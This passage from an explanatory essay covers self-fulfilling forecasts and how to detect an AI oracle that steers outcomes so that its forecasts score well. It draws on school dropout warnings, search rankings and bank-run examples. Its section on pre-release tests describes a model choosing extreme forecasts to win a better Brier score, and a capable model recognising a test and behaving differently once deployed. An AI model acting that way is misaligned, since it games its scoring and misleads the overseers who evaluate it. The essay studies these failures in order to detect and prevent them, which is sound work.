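| The chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast | 12% | 12% | 10.9% |
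| A forecast that is correct once published | 90% | 12% | 90% |
| The forecast with the best Brier score | 100% | 12% | 94.6% |

The oracle that says 90% has a flawless record if we look only at its published forecasts. The cases where the forecast was hidden show that publishing it causes most of the runs, and an effect this large would be visible with a dozen banks in each group. But the trial measures only the forecasts' influence. It can't establish steering, because the oracle may have drifted to 90% through retraining without anyone or anything selecting that forecast for its effect.

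To find out how a forecast has its effect, *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* suggests separating forecasts that nobody sees, forecasts that people see but don't act on, and forecasts that people use. For the lender, this would distinguish the effect of telling borrowers they are a bad risk from the effect of charging them more.

Researchers have run trials like these in American schools to test systems that warn teachers which pupils may drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2014 trial covering 73 schools and about 38,000 students. Roughly half the schools got a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. The schools also had trouble adopting the systems, so the results may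 apply more to forecasts that staff hardly use than to forecasts in general. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

A stronger design randomises the forecast itself. In the Oak School experiment of the 1960s, researchers told teachers that certain children were about to "bloom" intellectually, but had picked those children, about 20% of the pupils, at random. Eight months later, they had gained more in IQ than the rest. The forecasts were self-fulfilling even though they contained no information, although critics have long disputed the size of the effect.

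A company shouldn't lie to its users like this, but it could tell them that it adds a little noise to its forecasts. For the lender whose default rate is 4% plus half the forecast, randomly raising or lowering 8% forecasts by two percentage points would produce default rates of 9% and 7%. Detecting that difference takes about 2,900 loans in each group. The test shows whether forecasts affect defaults and also estimates the slope of the reaction function.

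None of this works for a newspaper's forecast about a single famous bank, because the newspaper can't hide the number from half the depositors.

### Estimating the effect from existing records

When nobody can withhold forecasts, the next best evidence comes from cases where similar people happened to get different forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proposes training a second model on past cases, with the original forecast as one of its inputs. That model can then estimate what would have happened to the same person after a different forecast.

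The answers are valid only under certain conditions:

- The forecast changes the outcome but not the inputs. This rules out borrowers who rearrange their finances to get a better score.
- The records include everything that influenced both the forecast and the outcome.
- The forecast varies for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Besides added noise and coarse answers, a forecasting model much more complicated than the real relationship between inputs and outcomes can provide this variation, because its quirks act like noise.

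Doctors sometimes treat patients despite a poor forecast, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that an AI system might be able to find these cases in large datasets. Comparing these patients with untreated ones could mislead, as with the banks that chose to pay dividends, because doctors may have treated the patients who looked stronger.

Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off gives a cleaner estimate of a label's effect. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored pupils' chances of graduating on time and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. Pupils just either side of the high-risk cut-off are much alike apart from the label. The difference in their graduation rates measures the label's effect on pupils near the cut-off, if those rates would have changed smoothly there without the labels.

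Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 such pupils. The high-risk label seemed to raise graduation by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. They would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80 over about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. But the scores themselves were far too pessimistic. White pupils with scores of around 35% graduated 80% of the time. Warnings that led to help could have raised graduation rates above the scores, but an effect of about five points can't explain a gap of 45 points.

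Non-White pupils with the same 80% graduation rate scored around 60%. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put White pupils ahead of others who were equally at risk. The researchers also argue that choosing pupils by their school and district alone would have worked just as well. These findings don't suggest steering. The score was a proxy for who needed help, and it gave Wisconsin a decent ranking of pupils, but there was no clear evidence that the ranking helped them.

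### Warning signs in ordinary records

An organisation that can't run a trial or find a useful cut-off can still watch for changes over time. If an oracle is steering, its forecasts should grow more extreme, and cases that looked alike before the forecast should turn out more alike afterwards. Several other things could cause the same changes.

| Cause | More extreme forecasts? | Similar cases turn out more alike? | Forecasts fit hidden cases? |
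|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retraining towards a self-fulfilling forecast | Often | Often | No |
| Better information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overconfidence | Yes | No | No |
| Easier questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the questions were easier. In a calm year for the economy, nearly all banks survive, and an honest oracle confidently predicts that they will. Without hidden cases, the records could look much the same as they would if the oracle had learned to calm depositors. These signs are therefore grounds for running a trial, but shouldn't be treated as conclusive on their own.

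It also helps to look for groups in which everyone now gets the same treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides who can have ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model excludes patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Without ECMO, their survival gets worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, nobody will find out, because none of them receives it.

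*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) presents an automatic method for detecting changes in the data that the predictions themselves caused. It had few false alarms and worked on partly artificial data, but ordinary changes in the world could mask those caused by the predictions.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity*, Feng and colleagues describe how to detect that a medical model is getting worse when doctors are treating the patients it flags. Their method tracks performance among comparable cases instead of across all patients, and signals a decline when the sum of small deviations passes a limit. It works if doctors' decisions depend only on recorded information, or if the bias from anything else they know stays constant. They used it to detect a risk model's declining calibration during the Covid pandemic.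 The method can show that a model's performance has declined, but not whether using the model harms anyone.

### How far a forecaster can move people

The damage that steering could do depends on how strongly people react. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this. Performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause by switching from its current system to another one available to it:

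power = max over alternatives *a* of the average of E[distance(outcome now, outcome under *a*)].

For the lender whose default rate is 4% plus half the forecast, the outcome is each borrower's chance of default. The current forecast of 8% produces a default rate of 8%. If the lender could choose any forecast from 0% to 20%, the default rate could fall to 4% or rise to 14%. The largest change, 6 percentage points, is the lender's power. Because the measure averages distances, opposite changes don't cancel. A navigation service that sends half its drivers north and half south has a lot of power even if average journey times stay the same.

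Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much accuracy it can gain by steering. An oracle with very little power can therefore do almost as well by learning from the data as by steering. In a model where people adapt to get better predictions, they also find that two firms offering identical services can each have no power, because users can switch. But if several AI oracles learned from the same data and publish the same forecast, changing one oracle's answer might have no effect, while the shared forecast could still cause a bank run.

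An investigator can use this measure without understanding the whole market. Power is the largest effect that any of the possible changes would have, so the measured effect of any one change is a lower limit on power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the measure can describe what a platform could plausibly do in future as well as what it has already done.

The best field measurement comes from web search, where a ranking is in effect a forecast of what the user will find useful. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page also had adverts or shopping boxes, the loss averaged 66%.

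If clicks stand in for usefulness, this is a causal form of Goodhart's law. The page was just as useful in second place but got far fewer clicks. If a search engine learned from raw clicks, the clicks caused by its own ranking would count as evidence that the ranking was right. The study covered only a small group of users and measured where they clicked, not whether they were worse off. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran the experiment without control over Google's algorithm, and outside auditors could test an AI forecaster similarly by changing the numbers that consenting users see.

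### Tests before release

Before anyone relies on an oracle, developers can test it for steering in a small artificial world, such as the bank example, where they know how readers react and steering would improve the score. They can describe the readers' reactions to the model, or let it learn them from simulated records, and then ask for a forecast in two conditions.

If testers tell the model that nobody will read its answer, the correct forecast is 12%. If they tell it that the newspaper will print the answer, 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. So a large difference between the answers in the two conditions doesn't prove steering, because an honest forecaster should take its readers into account. An answer of 100% is more suspicious, since it is wrong but would get the best Brier score.

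An overconfident model might also forecast 100%. To check, developers can ask it about a bank that has a 90% chance of a run whatever anyone publishes. If the model forecasts 90% there but 100% when readers react to the forecast, it is probably not just overconfident. Developers can also reverse the town's reactions so that a forecast can produce near-certain calm more easily than a near-certain run. The best-scoring forecast is then 0%, and a model that switches to 0% is choosing its forecast to get the best score.

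For forecasts about actions, the equivalent sign is a false claim that keeps the user from trying something, such as the claimed 95% death rate in the intensive care unit. Developers should repeat all these tests whenever they retrain the model or choose between versions, because selection can introduce steering that an earlier version didn't have.

Passing these tests is only modest evidence of safety. A capable model may recognise that a bank is invented, or disbelieve a statement that nobody will read its answer, and behave differently once real depositors are involved. It could also have learned to give textbook answers to toy problems, in which case passing is weak evidence of how it handles a real question from a central bank.

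Developers can make the test harder to recognise by using real customers' questions and telling the model truthfully whether anyone will read its answer. They decide this at random and keep to the result. They should leave those answers out of training, because a counterfactual oracle's safety depends on its not knowing the result of the random draw. Few tests of this kind seem to have been published, and the learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments were far too small to recognise a test.

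### What to monitor

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) call on researchers to investigate and manage performative prediction. They argue that performative prediction creates new responsibilities for developers, regulators and the organisations that use the systems, but that work on the ethics of algorithms has largely neglected it and concentrated on bias and discrimination.

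Managing the risk of steering and harm would require routine monitoring, some of which regulators already expect. But van Amsterdam and colleagues find that American and European guidance on medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which can improve while patients do worse. They suggest that hospitals also consider tracking treatment decisions and patient outcomes. A simple before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because other policies change at the same time.

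Not every system justifies a trial with thousands of people. Fybish and Susnjak propose sorting systems by how strongly their predictions influence events and how serious the consequences would be. A forecast that strongly affects whether patients live should get a randomised trial, while occasional checks would probably be enough for one that slightly affects which reminder letter they receive.

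All of these tests depend on records kept from the first day. For each forecast, the records should include the model version, who saw the answer and when, what they did about it, and what happened. Wisconsin ran its warning system from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. Researchers could estimate how the high-risk label affected graduation rates, but they couldn't tell from the state's records whether tutoring worked better than counselling, or whether a labelled pupil had received any help.
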